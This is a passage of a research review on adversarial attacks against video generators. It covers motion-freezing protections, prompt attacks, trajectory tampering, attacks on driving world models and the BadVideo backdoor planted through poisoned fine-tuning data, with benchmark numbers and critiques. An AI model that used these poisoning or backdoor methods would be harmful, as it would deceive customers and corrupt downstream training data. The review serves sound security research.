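In a plot of the attention matrix, normal attention appears as a bright diagonal and collapsed attention as vertical stripes. Yu and colleagues show this change for attacked clips. Chowdhury and colleagues saw a similar change on Stable Video Diffusion, with the stripe in the first column. Their target matrix, which copies the first frame, is a special case of a rank-one matrix.

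To bring about the collapse, MEDUSA minimises the nuclear norm of the attention matrix, which is the sum of its singular values:

‖A‖* = σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_F

Any matrix is a sum of rank-one patterns, and the singular values give their strengths. The normal matrix in the table has singular values of 1, 0.75 and 0.55, which add up to 2.30. The rank-one matrix has a single non-zero value of 1.17. Because each row adds up to 1, the largest singular value is at least 1, so an attack that pushes the sum towards 1 has to shrink the other singular values towards zero.

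Yu and colleagues prefer this objective to a fixed target because the fixed target gave vanishing gradients and did not optimise reliably. The softmax that produces the weights may explain this. The derivative of a weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), which is 0.21 for a weight of 0.3 but only about 0.001 for a weight of 0.001. In a normal clip, a late frame may give the first frame almost no weight, which leaves PGD with hardly any gradient for raising it. The nuclear norm doesn't require any particular frame to gain weight. Vid-Freeze nevertheless succeeded with a fixed target on Stable Video Diffusion.

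Rank collapse in a still clip could also be a consequence of the stillness, because frames with identical features have identical attention rows. The best evidence that attention causes the freezing is therefore that motion stopped when Chowdhury and colleagues overwrote the weights by hand. The success of an attack that optimises only the nuclear norm also supports this conclusion.

According to the lay summary of *MEDUSA*, the method froze motion more reliably than earlier defences across several video generators. In Yu and colleagues' examples, competing attacks leave some foreground or background movement, shift the colours or damage the scene's structure, while MEDUSA's clips look static and keep their content.

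*Temporal State Transport in Video Generation* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found a milder form of the same pattern in models that nobody had attacked. In some deep layers, mostly at early denoising steps, frames spread their attention widely and the attention matrix lost much of its variety. The team sharpened attention there and softened it where frames drew too little on each other. On Wan 2.2, this raised motion smoothness from 97.36 to 97.87 on only three prompts, and fifty raters who saw clips for 30 prompts scored the corrected clips higher on all five criteria, including natural motion.

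### Suppressing motion through the prompt

Text-to-video models have no photograph to alter, and their users often have no access to the internals. Li, Min and colleagues (2025), in *T2VAttack*, change words in the prompt instead and observe only the resulting clips. Their temporal objective adds up the optical flow between neighbouring frames:

f(V) = Σ ρ(V_t, V_{t+1}), summed from t = 1 to T − 1

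Here ρ is the strength of the flow that RAFT estimates, and T is the number of frames. The attack looks for a similar prompt that minimizes f, ideally producing a completely static clip.

One version of the attack removes each word of the prompt in turn, generates a clip, and ranks the words by how much motion disappears. It then replaces up to three of the highest-ranked words with synonyms from a lexical database, which can produce clumsy prompts. "A mechanic changing a tire" became "a mechanic alter a tyre", and a cow running to join its herd became "a moo-cow lam to conjoin a herd".

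The other version puts one unrelated word in front of the prompt, as in "guavas a car turning a corner". It draws 64 candidates at random from a list of 74,495 words, generates a clip with each, and keeps the word whose clip has the least motion. Nouns and verbs were overrepresented among the selected words.

Li, Min and colleagues tested four open models on 52 prompts about movement. They ran a parallel attack on 105 other prompts, this time trying to reduce the match between the clip and the original prompt, which they measured with a network that compares video and text. Both scores run from 0 to 100:

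| Model | Motion: original | Synonyms | Inserted word | Match to prompt: original | Synonyms | Inserted word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScope | 45.2 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 81.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| CogVideoX | 83.6 | 29.3 | 20.7 | 79.8 | 52.7 | 55.1 |
| Open-Sora | 67.9 | 19.4 | 5.5 | 80.1 | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| HunyuanVideo | 72.1 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 83.0 | 58.8 | 61.6 |

Inserting a single word into the prompt almost eliminated motion on ModelScope and Open-Sora. The effect was weaker on HunyuanVideo, which rewrites prompts before using them and so partly neutralises the extra word. Misspelling the inserted word to disguise it weakened the attack on all four models.

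Motion scores fell by 30 to 63 points and match scores by 21 to 30. The larger drop in motion scores doesn't prove that motion is easier to disrupt than content, because a still clip scores zero for motion, while an unrelated clip usually keeps some similarity to the text.

The choice of prompts seems to explain little of the drop in motion. Li, Min and colleagues kept only prompts that produced a lot of movement on all four models, so almost any change might lower the score. However, an attack designed for image generators, which adds five characters to the prompt, lowered motion by at most 6.7 points and slightly increased it on two models. A more serious concern is that the inserted-word attack picks the stillest of 64 clips, and the reported score is the one used to pick it, so some of the drop may be luck.

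Less flow also doesn't necessarily mean that the requested subject stopped moving. On CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, some altered prompts made the moving object smaller or the background calmer. To separate motion from content, Li, Min and colleagues added a term on ModelScope that rewards similarity to a still made from the middle frame of the original clip. Without the term, the motion score was 3.4 and similarity to the original clip was 67.0 out of 100. With the term at its strongest setting, they were 6.8 and 86.2. An attack can therefore remove most of the motion while keeping much more of the scene, at least on ModelScope, the oldest and weakest of the four models.

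Trying out prompts is slow. A single HunyuanVideo clip at the highest quality can take up to 50 minutes to generate, so 64 clips could take more than two days. The tests used two-second clips at lower quality.

### Frozen or broken

Freezing works best against forgeries that do harm through what the person appears to do, such as punching or embracing someone, because a frozen clip never shows the act. But the forger still has a clean likeness, which can be used with a false caption or given a slow zoom in ordinary editing software. A protection that distorts the face can also spoil some of these uses if the distortion is strong enough to hide the person's identity.

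Song and colleagues found that prompts calling for little movement weaken protection by visible failure. Such prompts are also difficult for freezing methods. There is less motion to suppress, but the small movement that remains may be the harmful part, as when a politician's lips form words. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that attacks that weaken temporal features across the whole clip offer limited control over subtle or local motion.

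Average flow can be low even when a small part of the frame moves visibly. If a mouth fills 1% of the frame and moves by 5 pixels while the rest stays still, the average is 0.05 pixels, the same as Vid-Freeze achieved on CogVideoX. Dynamic degree, which averages only the largest 5% of movements, would be 1 pixel. Measuring flow in the face or hands would be a better test for portraits.

Consistency scores are misleading for judging a freeze because they can rise when the attack succeeds. *IPV-Bench* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of image protections, measures protection as the relative fall in such scores. By that rule, Vid-Freeze's rise from 0.980 to 0.990 on Stable Video Diffusion would count as −1%, as if it had helped the forger. Gui and colleagues excluded static clips from their averages, which would remove Vid-Freeze's successes altogether. The diagnostic that Tang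 and colleagues use for attention also fails on a freeze. It subtracts the variety of the whole attention matrix from the spread within its rows. When every frame copies the first, both are zero, so the matrix counts as balanced.

A fair test of freezing would compare flow in protected and clean clips, use photographs and prompts that normally produce strong motion, and check separately that the subject is still present. Vid-Freeze meets the first two conditions reasonably well, and its human raters preferred freezing to distortion on CogVideoX, by 4.9 to 2.9. That margin depends on a reproduction of one competitor, so it is stronger evidence that freezing can block an action than that freezing is the better protection overall.

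## How well protection of images and videos holds up

Most of the evidence for image protection comes from the teams that designed the methods. IPV-Bench, the comparison mentioned above, tests several methods under the same conditions. Its developers criticize earlier studies for using different measures and settings, often testing a method only on the generator it was built for, and relying on narrow sets of images. Earlier tests on Stable Video Diffusion also used clips only about a second long.

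### Five protections under one protocol

IPV-Bench has 500 images, with 100 each of faces, artworks, landscapes, everyday objects and animals. Vision-language models wrote the prompts, playing a user who wants to misuse the image and make it move vividly. IPV-Bench compares two protections for video generators, I2VGuard and VGMShield, with three developed for still images, PhotoGuard, Mist and EditShield. Each could change a colour value by up to 16/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with the same limit served as a baseline.

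The tests used three open generators and one commercial one, ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 Pro, and clips lasted 2.6 to 6.1 seconds. The main measure was FVD, and a higher value here means that protection changed the clips more. An FVD below a generator's noise floor is indistinguishable from no protection. The table also gives LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different the protected image looks from the original, averaged over the five kinds of image. Lower LPIPS means less visible noise.

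| Treatment | LPIPS | FVD: Wan 2.2 | SkyReels-V2 | Stable Video Diffusion | Seedance 1.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhotoGuard | 0.20 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Mist | 0.36 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| I2VGuard | 0.09 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| VGMShield | 0.24 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| EditShield | 0.18 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Random noise | – | 6.0 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Noise floor | – | 5.8 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 5.9 |

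Only 4 of the 20 combinations of protection and generator exceeded the floor, and none of them involved Seedance. Random noise exceeded the floor on two generators. Mist had the largest effect but also the most visible noise. Landscapes showed the noise most, and no kind of image was consistently easier to protect.

However, FVD measures temporal faults poorly, so these results may understate the damage to the clips' temporal consistency. IPV-Bench also combines six VBench scores, including subject consistency and motion smoothness. On this combined score, Mist did more damage than random noise on three of the four generators, including Seedance (1.26 against 0.50). Mist lowered subject consistency by 4% to 7% on all four.

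IPV-Bench may also have tested a weakened version of I2VGuard. It describes its version as a perturbation of temporal attention, but the original method also attacks the encoder, and that attack seemed to matter most in the original ablation. The faint noise in the table suggests that the tested version used little of its budget. The benchmark also leaves out the newer methods that target transformer-based generators, so it is better evidence against the older protections than against the whole approach.

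### Generators the protection was not built for

Because the forger chooses the generator, protection has to work on generators other than the one it was computed on. Vu and colleagues computed protective patterns on CogVideoX and tested them on Open-Sora, where the face-similarity score fell from 0.598 to 0.467. Patterns computed on Open-Sora itself did only slightly better, lowering the score to 0.461. The transferred patterns were less effective on DynamiCrafter, an older design, where they lowered the score from 0.528 to 0.294, compared with 0.151 for patterns computed on DynamiCrafter itself.

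Lee and colleagues retested this method on the same pair of generators with half the budget, 8/255, and got a much weaker result. Subject consistency on Open-Sora fell only from 95.17 to 94.55. Their own method did little better, at 93.58, although it reached 77.62 with a budget of 6/255 when they computed the patterns on Open-Sora. The two studies used different budgets and measures, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A perturbation may transfer well enough to change a face without making the clip much less consistent.

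In tests of *HARU*, the method that tries to block only harmful prompts, protection also depended heavily on the direction of transfer. The tests used 15 synthetic photographs and three unwanted actions, giving 45 clips per condition, and reworded prompts that had not been used in the optimisation. On Wan 2.2, the unwanted action appeared in 18 clips from unprotected photographs and in 14 from photographs with HARU patterns, whether the patterns were computed on CogVideoX or on Wan itself. With the original wording, Wan's own patterns had cut the number from 19 to 8, so in this case rewording the prompts weakened the protection more than changing the generator did. HARU patterns computed on Wan gave no protection on CogVideoX, where the unwanted action appeared in 8 clips, compared with 7 from unprotected photographs.

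### Compression, resizing and cleaning

Compression or resizing on upload may weaken protection before a forger sees the image. IPV-Bench tested durability on 150 images that normally produce strong motion. Even before processing, only three of 15 combinations of protection method and video model exceeded the noise floor. JPEG compression, video compression and added noise each pushed Mist below the floor on Stable Video Diffusion, but both Mist and I2VGuard stayed above it on Wan. I2VGuard's FVD there was 16.2 before processing and between 15.7 and 18.5 afterwards, against a floor of 13.0. The developers' summary that simple processing breaks the few effective cases is therefore too strong.

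Lee and colleagues tested five protections on CogVideoX. Their own method lowered subject consistency from 94.83 to 80.63, but the score rose to 86.11 after JPEG compression and to 86.12 after cleaning with GrIDPure. A variant that also alters the image's low and high frequencies lost much less of its effect, with the score rising from 78.30 to 80.14 after compression and to 79.60 after cleaning. I2VGuard's score hardly changed after compression, but the method had lowered it only to 92.52, so it may look durable because it had little effect to lose.

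Cleaning can also damage the likeness that the forger wants. When Vu and colleagues applied a different cleaner, DiffPure, to their protected photographs, the face score fell further, from 0.46 to 0.33. The protection of the face also survived resizing, which their transfer tests required for each generator. Changes to colour and broad structure seem to last better than fine pixel noise, although no study has compared all these methods under the same processing.

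### Why a video is harder to protect than a photograph

A person who posts videos is exposed in more ways than one who posts only images. A forger can animate a single frame, edit the whole video with a prompt, or train a generator on several videos to imitate the person. The last two are hard to prevent by protecting each frame separately.

*Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the problem to the video encoder, which turns T frames into (T − 1)/r + 1 latents, where r is the compression factor. With r = 4, a clip of 121 frames becomes 31 latents. The first latent depends only on the first frame, but each later one combines several frames. The noise patterns for those frames are computed separately, so they may not push the latent in the same direction.

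Huang and colleagues computed noise for individual frames and passed the protected frames through the encoder and decoder of LTX-2.3. A single protected frame came back almost black. When they protected every frame of a video, the opening was damaged but the picture gradually recovered. A video made by repeating one protected frame stayed almost black, so recovery required frames with different content and was not simply the encoder filtering out the noise. When they changed the encoder so that it could use future frames, the picture recovered throughout, including the opening. These checks support their explanation that the encoder restores the content by combining frames.

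Here the effect fades even though every frame carries noise. Long and colleagues also found fading in image-to-video models, but in those models the later frames given to the encoder are blank.

Attention gives editing models a second way to recover what noise has hidden in one frame, by drawing on the frames around it.

### VideoGuard: disturbing an edit

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) designed *VideoGuard*, a protection against video editing that treats all frames as one object. The editing methods they studied run denoising backwards to turn the source video into a noisy latent, then denoise that latent under a new prompt. The latent carries the source video's motion. In one example, the latent of a skiing video produced skiing under several prompts, while a random latent produced unrelated motion.

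The first stage of VideoGuard looks for a nearby latent that leads to a bad edit. If Z = [z₁, …, z_n] holds the latents of n frames, the motion is the list of differences between neighbours:

M(Z) = [z₂ − z₁, …, z_n − z_{n−1}]

The loss, added up over the early denoising steps, is roughly

‖Z − Z_target‖ + λ · ‖M(Z) − M(Z_target)‖

The first term attacks content, the second attacks motion, and λ sets the balance between them. Cao and colleagues set the target to zero, so the second term pushes the differences between frames towards zero. The second stage searches for a faint change to the video that makes the editor arrive at the bad latent. It uses particle swarm optimisation, which tries many candidates and moves them towards the best ones found so far. This avoids the memory needed to compute gradients for every pixel.

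They tested 80 pairs of a video and an editing prompt on three early diffusion editors, Tune-A-Video, FateZero and Video-P2P:

| Protection of the source video | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness | Human rating of frame consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.45 | 89.82 | 4.80 |
| Random noise | 91.40 | 92.53 | 4.78 |
| PhotoGuard on each frame | 90.83 | 91.41 | 4.75 |
| VideoGuard | 79.08 | 80.73 | 2.60 |

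PhotoGuard did not disrupt consistency when applied frame by frame, as expected from the argument about borrowing between frames. The motion term also mattered. Motion smoothness was 87.6 with λ at 0.01, which gave the term almost no weight, and 80.0 with λ at 5. A budget of 4/255 had almost no effect, and Cao and colleagues recommend 8/255 to 16/255 as a compromise between strength and visibility.

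Each video had only eight frames, and protecting it took about 70 minutes on an A100 graphics processor. For longer videos, Cao and colleagues suggest dividing them into segments and protecting key frames. Protecting every frame of a ten-second clip at 24 frames per second would instead take about 35 hours, since the clip contains 30 eight-frame segments. The method also works less well against some editors that take guidance beyond the prompt.

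### One pattern for all of a person's videos

Huang and colleagues tried to protect videos against customisation, in which a forger makes a generator produce new videos of a particular person. The forger can either train a small add-on to the generator on the person's videos or give a single frame to an image-to-video model. Both methods use the encoder, so the protection tries to move the protected video's latents as far as possible from those of the clean video.

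Noise optimised for one complete video protected that video well, but most of the protection disappeared when Huang and colleagues cut a protected 25-frame clip to its last nine frames. The same noise did not protect another video at all. They therefore compute a nine-frame pattern from short windows taken from 15 clips of the same person, and repeat it for the length of any new video. The windows are long enough to cover most of the earlier frames that influence a latent.

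The pattern must also survive processing that blends neighbouring frames, as a change of frame rate can. If the noise at one pixel is +8 in one frame and −8 in the next, their average is zero, but two values of +8 keep their full strength. Huang and colleagues build this consistency into the pattern by writing its n-th frame as

δ_n = (δ₁ + … + δ_{n−1})/(n − 1) + θ_n

The pattern added to each frame starts from the average of the earlier frames' patterns, plus a part specific to that frame, θ_n. If the first two patterns have values of 6 and 4 at a pixel, the third starts from 5 there. A second loss rewards patterns that still disturb the encoder after neighbouring frames are averaged.

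The main test covered 20 people from each of three video collections, with separate clips for computing and testing the patterns. The scores below measure how closely faces in videos generated by LTX-2.3 resemble the real person, so lower scores mean better protection. IDProtector, an image method applied to each frame, was the strongest competitor.

| Collection | Trained on videos: clean | IDProtector | New method | One frame: clean | IDProtector | New method |
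| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HDTF | 0.598 | 0.430 | 0.077 | 0.607 | 0.179 | 0.129 |
| CelebV-HQ | 0.630 | 0.446 | 0.113 | 0.611 | 0.232 | 0.139 |
| TalkVid | 0.623 | 0.431 | 0.160 | 0.628 | 0.310 | 0.275 |

The advantage is much larger when the forger trains on whole videos, where the noise in different frames has to work together. Temporal smoothing did not weaken the method. On TalkVid, its score after training was between 0.097 and 0.136 with three kinds of smoothing that the optimisation had not used. Noise optimised separately for each video scored 0.001 before smoothing, which is almost perfect protection, but between 0.463 and 0.503 afterwards. Without the built-in consistency, the new method scored 0.010 before smoothing and up to 0.313 afterwards, so consistency makes the protection somewhat weaker before smoothing but far more durable.

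The protection could change each colour value by at most 0.1, on a scale that isn't stated. That would be about 25 of 255 levels if colours run from 0 to 1, and about 13 if they run from −1 to 1. On a quality score where clean videos get about 100, protected videos got 83 to 85, while videos with random noise of the same maximum size got 93 to 94. The protective pattern is therefore more noticeable than its maximum size suggests. Whoever protects the video also needs access to the encoder.

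### The case for and against protection

Protection needs no cooperation from the forger or the company behind the generator. *HARU* points out that safeguards inside one model are of little use if a forger can switch to another, whereas noise added to a photograph stays with it. Cao and colleagues aim to make forgery harder rather than impossible, and even one extra step may deter someone who wants a quick fake from a convenient app.

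The main objection is that the owner has to act first and cannot change a photograph's noise once others have saved it, while generators gain new encoders and new ways of using an image. A detector can be updated, though it helps only after someone has made the fake. Noise sometimes works on a generator it was not built for, as when patterns from CogVideoX changed faces on Open-Sora, but an owner cannot know in advance which later models it will affect.

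The forger can also try repeatedly. If protection ruins 90% of clips and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one usable clip in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Average scores don't capture this. The forger could also avoid the protection altogether by using an older, unprotected photograph of the same person. Protecting one item may take 25 to 70 minutes of data-centre computing, while compression on upload takes no effort from the forger. A single pattern that works on any photograph would require less computing, but when Lee and colleagues made one, subject consistency fell only to 91.74, compared with 80.63 for patterns computed for each photograph.

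The IPV-Bench paper suggests that users and platforms already overestimate these methods. This false confidence can do harm if it leads someone to post a photograph they would otherwise have kept private. It matters less for a photograph that will be public anyway, and partial protection against a few common generators may then be worth having. Current evidence gives little reason to rely on that protection against a patient forger who can choose among models.

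## Attacks that keep the video smooth but make it wrong

An attacker who wants people or machines to rely on a clip needs it to look normal while showing the wrong thing. A car in simulated traffic might leave its lane, or a sign in the background might turn into an insult, with no flicker to alert anyone. Image protection, by contrast, works when the clip looks broken or doesn't move.

The generator's tendency towards consistency helps this attacker. Because attention shares information between frames, if an object is slightly misplaced, the model will usually redraw it and its surroundings to fit the new position. If the displacement grows slowly, every frame is consistent with its neighbours, and the error continues to the end of the clip. It looks like ordinary motion, so the usual consistency scores don't detect it.

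### Pushing an object off its path

Some image-to-video models let the user specify an object's path. The user supplies a photograph and a box for each frame, and the model animates the object so that it follows the boxes. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CtrlAttack*, attack this control by adding a running sum of small steps to the path. If p_t is the intended position in frame t and v_t is the attacker's step for that frame, the new position is

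p̃_t = p_t + u_t, where u_t = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_t

Suppose an attack moves an object an extra 1.5 pixels to the right in every frame. The object is 1.5 pixels off course in the first frame, 3 in the second and 24 in the sixteenth. A viewer would hardly notice a change of 1.5 pixels between two frames, but 24 pixels is almost 5% of the width of a 512-pixel frame.

The sum alone doesn't guarantee smoothness, since a sum of steps can describe any path, however jerky. The smoothness comes from a restriction on the steps, which Xu and colleagues build from a few slow cosine waves. In the standard form of this basis, for a clip of T frames,

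v_t = a₀ + a₁·cos(π(2t − 1)/2T) + a₂·cos(2π(2t − 1)/2T) + …

The attacker chooses only the first few of the numbers a₀, a₁, a₂, …, far fewer than one per frame. The constant a₀ produces the steady push in the example. Each of the other waves adds up to zero over the clip, so it bends the object's path but doesn't change where the object ends up. If the 1.5-pixel steps went left or right at random, they would mostly cancel, and the typical displacement after 16 frames would be 6 pixels.

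With black-box access, the attacker changes only the boxes. The attack generates clips with random variations of the wave coefficients, follows the object in each clip with a separate tracker, and shifts the coefficients towards the variations that most disturbed the intended motion. With white-box access, the attack uses gradients and acts inside the model, where the generator reads its internal features from a grid of points within each box. The attack moves those points by the same kind of running sum.

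The white-box version is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' rule that the attacker may alter only the path, not change the photograph's pixels or add noise to the latents. The grid points can move separately, so the left side of a car could shift while the right side stays put. No shift of the box has that effect, because it would be equivalent to moving the whole grid by one amount. The warp rearranges existing features without adding noise, which respects the wording about latents, but it still requires interference with the running model. The black-box results are therefore better evidence of what someone could achieve by tampering with a path.

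Xu and colleagues tested four models on 100 videos from a public collection. In the table, path error is the average distance between the object's path in the clip and the path the user intended. FID is the single-frame counterpart of FVD. Each pair of numbers gives the white-box result first, then the black-box one.

| Model | Path error, clean | Path error, attacked | Success rate | Change in FID | Change in FVD |
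| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MOFT | 27.8 | 33.0 / 30.2 | 90% / 83% | +3.6 / +2.2 | +92 / +20 |
| DragAnything | 26.4 | 32.7 / 29.4 | 94% / 89% | +1.6 / +0.6 | +1 / +7 |
| SG-I2V | 26.4 | 34.9 / 29.6 | 91% / 81% | +12.2 / +3.2 | −101 / −67 |
| AnyI2V | 27.7 | 35.6 / 31.3 | 92% / 85% | +5.3 / −5.4 | −144 / −454 |

The success rates make the attacks look stronger than the path errors do. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if it raises the path error at all, so a change with purely random effects would succeed on about half of the clips. The average error rose by 19% to 32% with white-box access and by only 9% to 13% with black-box access. Even without an attack, the models follow paths rather loosely, and this inaccuracy makes up most of the error in the attacked clips.

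The black-box result is also weak evidence of a flaw in the generators, because the model receives the altered path but the score compares its clip with the original path. A generator that followed the altered path perfectly would therefore count as successfully attacked. The vulnerability is in whatever carries the path from the user to the model, such as a plug-in or a shared project file. Comparing the finished clip with the original request would expose the change.

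According to the abstract of *CtrlAttack*, FID changes by no more than 6 and FVD by no more than 130. The paper's results exceed both limits. FID rises by 12.2 for SG-I2V, and FVD falls by 144 and 454 for AnyI2V. A fall counts as an improvement, which Xu and colleagues attribute to a shift to stable but incorrect motion. Given FVD's known weaknesses, a change of 454 on only 100 clips is weak evidence that quality improved or worsened.

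The ablation on AnyI2V supports the idea that the push has to build up over time. When Xu and colleagues changed each frame independently, success fell to 35% with white-box access and 22% with black-box access. When they kept the smooth basis but optimised the displacements directly, without the running sum, it fell to 23% and 15%. Removing the running sum therefore lowered success more, although they describe it as the milder change. All four rates are below the 50% that random effects would give, presumably because many clips stayed the same or followed the path slightly better. The attack handles one object at a time, and Xu and colleagues leave scenes with several controlled objects to later work.

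### Driving videos with the wrong traffic

Developers of self-driving systems use driving world models to generate synthetic video for training and testing. DriveDreamer and its successor DriveDreamer2 take as input a detailed map of lanes, crossings and traffic lights, and a 3D box for every road user that gives its position, size and heading. The models rely on these inputs to keep cars and pedestrians in sensible places from one frame to the next. *When World Models Dream Wrong* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents PhysCond-WMA, an attack that tries to exploit this dependence.

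The targeted version starts from a picture of what the attacker would like to see, for example a street scene into which an image editor has painted an extra car. It then interferes with the model's 25 denoising steps. During the early steps, it adds a small correction to the noise ε that the model predicts:

ε̃ = ε + 0.1·∇L

Here L measures the difference between the attacked run and a clean one. This quality-preserving stage ends as soon as L falls below 0.15. During the remaining steps, the attack steers towards the target picture:

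ε̃ = 0.9·ε + 0.1·(∇A − 0.6·∇L)

A is the similarity between the current result and the target, and the term with L limits the damage to the picture. The model's ordinary prediction still dominates each step, which keeps the video plausible. Because each step starts from the previous step's altered result, small changes can add up to a different scene. The untargeted version has no target picture and only pushes generation away from its normal course.

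Guo and colleagues generated 100 clips for each experiment:

| Model and attack | FID | FVD | Success, human judges | Success, GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DriveDreamer, clean | 52.6 | 452.0 | – | – |
| DriveDreamer, untargeted | 54.9 | 481.6 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| DriveDreamer, targeted | 54.1 | 474.3 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| DriveDreamer2, clean | 18.4 | 74.9 | – | – |
| DriveDreamer2, untargeted | 21.6 | 77.3 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
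| DriveDreamer2, targeted | 20.5 | 75.7 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The targeted attack on DriveDreamer2 raised FVD by only 1%, from 74.9 to 75.7, while human judges considered more than half of the clips successful attacks. FID rose by 11%, so single frames did suffer somewhat. The figures for the older DriveDreamer need more caution because Guo and colleagues retrained it from scratch, yet their clean scores are identical to the published ones listed in *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025). If they copied the published scores, the comparison mixes the effect of the attack with the effect of retraining.

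The judges gave each clip three scores between 0 and 1, for unclear traffic elements, breaks in physical logic and unsafe driving. An average above 0.5 counted as a success. The human judges were 20 adults with driving experience, and at least two of them watched each clip. Guo and colleagues list ten successful examples. In five, the driving is wrong, such as a speed that doesn't fit a wait at a red light or a car that enters a junction without slowing. In the other five, the scene is wrong, such as missing crossing lines or a car that has turned into a truck.

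GPT-5 counted far fewer attacks as successful than people did. For the targeted attack on DriveDreamer2, the success rate was 0.30 when judged by GPT-5 and 0.55 when judged by people. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-5's reliance on how individual frames look. In one clip, an oncoming bus becomes a truck although each frame looks normal, and only the human judges counted the attack as successful. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support, using pairs of videos made to show the same things and differ only in timing, such as a person shaking a cup or holding it still. GPT-5 answered every question correctly for 46.3% of the pairs, compared with 98.2% for people. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models may judge timing better.

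The scoring rule may also explain part of the gap. A sharp clip in which a bus becomes a truck could get 0 for clarity, 0.8 for logic and 0.2 for safety, the default when no hazard appears. The average is 0.33, which counts as a failed attack. A judge who applies the rule literally will reject some of the most deceptive clips, which a judge going by overall impression will accept.

Guo and colleagues give no success rate for clean clips, which may also contain strange traffic. Their ablation on DriveDreamer2 partly makes up for this. When they ran only the quality-preserving stage, human judges counted 3% to 4% of clips as successes, so the judges evidently did not fault every clip. The steering stage alone reached 6% to 11% and raised FVD to 97 in the untargeted version and 105 in the targeted one. The two stages together were much more effective than either alone.

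To measure the harm to other systems, Guo and colleagues added 800 generated frames to the training data of FCOS3D, a network that locates road users in 3D. Its average precision was 30.2 without generated frames, 30.9 with clean frames from DriveDreamer and 29.8 with attacked ones. With DriveDreamer2, it was 31.7 for clean frames and 30.4 for attacked ones. Both falls are about 4% in relative terms, and the attacked DriveDreamer frames were slightly worse than no extra data. Differences this small can arise by chance between training runs, and Guo and colleagues report only one result per condition.

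The planning test uses DriveDreamer's ability to predict driving actions as well as video (*DriveDreamer*, 2023). Under attack, the average distance between its planned route and the recorded one over the next three seconds rose 14%, from 0.29 to 0.33 metres. The collision rate rose 27%, from 0.15% to 0.19%. The harm of about 20% in the attack paper's abstract is roughly the average of these two increases. In absolute terms, the average distance grew by four centimetres and the collision rate by four per 10,000. No car followed the plans, even in simulation, so the test cannot show whether a vehicle would have corrected the error or made it worse.

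The attack also assumes extensive access. Guo and colleagues describe a white-box attacker who adds a perturbation to the map and box data, but their printed algorithm changes the predicted noise while the model is running, so someone who could only edit a map file could not carry it out. The map and boxes do seem to matter, because the targeted attack succeeded in 40% of cases through the map alone, 39% through the boxes alone and 55% through both. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise cautions that this is a digital attack on the model's conditions and not evidence that anyone moved a physical object on a road.

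The most plausible attacker is perhaps a supplier of synthetic driving data, who already runs the generator and needs the clips to pass a customer's quality checks. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, study a supplier who does not need to run the generator. This supplier sells recordings of safe robot behaviour with small changes to the frames, and the customer's own world model turns them into harmful training data. The supplier needs white-box access to a copy of that world model to compute the changes, but needs no access to the customer's system.

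### Content hidden in what the prompt leaves open

A prompt about a woman talking to the camera doesn't specify the room, the objects in it or any changes during the clip, so the generator has to fill them in. *BadVideo* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom to build a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger. The trigger here is a piece of text in the prompt. The triggered clip still shows what the user asked for, but includes the attacker's content in the parts that the prompt left open.

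In this scenario, a customer pays an outside firm to fine-tune a video model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. The firm mixes poisoned examples into that dataset. The customer checks the usual quality scores, finds nothing unusual and puts the model into service.

Wang and colleagues hid content in three ways. The first splits an offensive word between earlier and later frames, so that no single frame contains it but a viewer reads the whole word. The second changes a billboard in the background from political content to an insult. The third changes the mood of the whole scene, for example from a peaceful setting to a ruined one. For each poisoned clip, they prepared the first and last frames and used an ordinary video model to generate a smooth transition between them.

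People are good at recognising content that is carried only by change over time. In *Time Blindness*, Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) hid words and shapes this way in sequences of noise-like frames. Human viewers recognised them with over 98% accuracy, while the video-reading models of the time scored 0%.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, LaVie and Open-Sora, on 1,000 videos, of which 200 were poisoned. Volunteers then looked for the hidden content in 100 randomly chosen clips, and a video-reading language model judged whether triggered clips still matched their prompts. The FVD column refers to prompts without the trigger:

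| Model | Hidden content | Clips where viewers found it | Clips that kept the requested content | FVD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaVie | None (clean fine-tuning) | 0% | 78.5% | 327 |
| LaVie | Split word | 92.3% | 74.2% | 353 |
| LaVie | Changing billboard | 91.6% | 72.8% | 342 |
| LaVie | Changing mood | 90.2% | 76.4% | 320 |
| Open-Sora | None (clean fine-tuning) | 0% | 89.6% | 311 |
| Open-Sora | Split word | 79.5% | 72.6% | 355 |
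| Open-Sora | Changing billboard | 83.3% | 71.0% | 358 |
| Open-Sora | Changing mood | 93.5% | 74.9% | 312 |

All three backdoored versions of LaVie had a better FVD than the original model before fine-tuning, which scored 394. A customer who relied on FVD would have accepted them. The hidden content interfered more with the requested content on Open-Sora, where the share of clips that kept what the prompt had asked for fell by 15 to 19 percentage points. This drop appears only when the trigger is present, so routine checks would not reveal it.

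The backdoor was also hard to remove. Wang and colleagues trained the models further on clean videos, using a tenth of the original amount of data for up to 100 passes, but an automatic judge still found the hidden content in more than 80% of triggered clips. Scrambling the prompt didn't help either, because it destroyed the requested content before it disabled the trigger.
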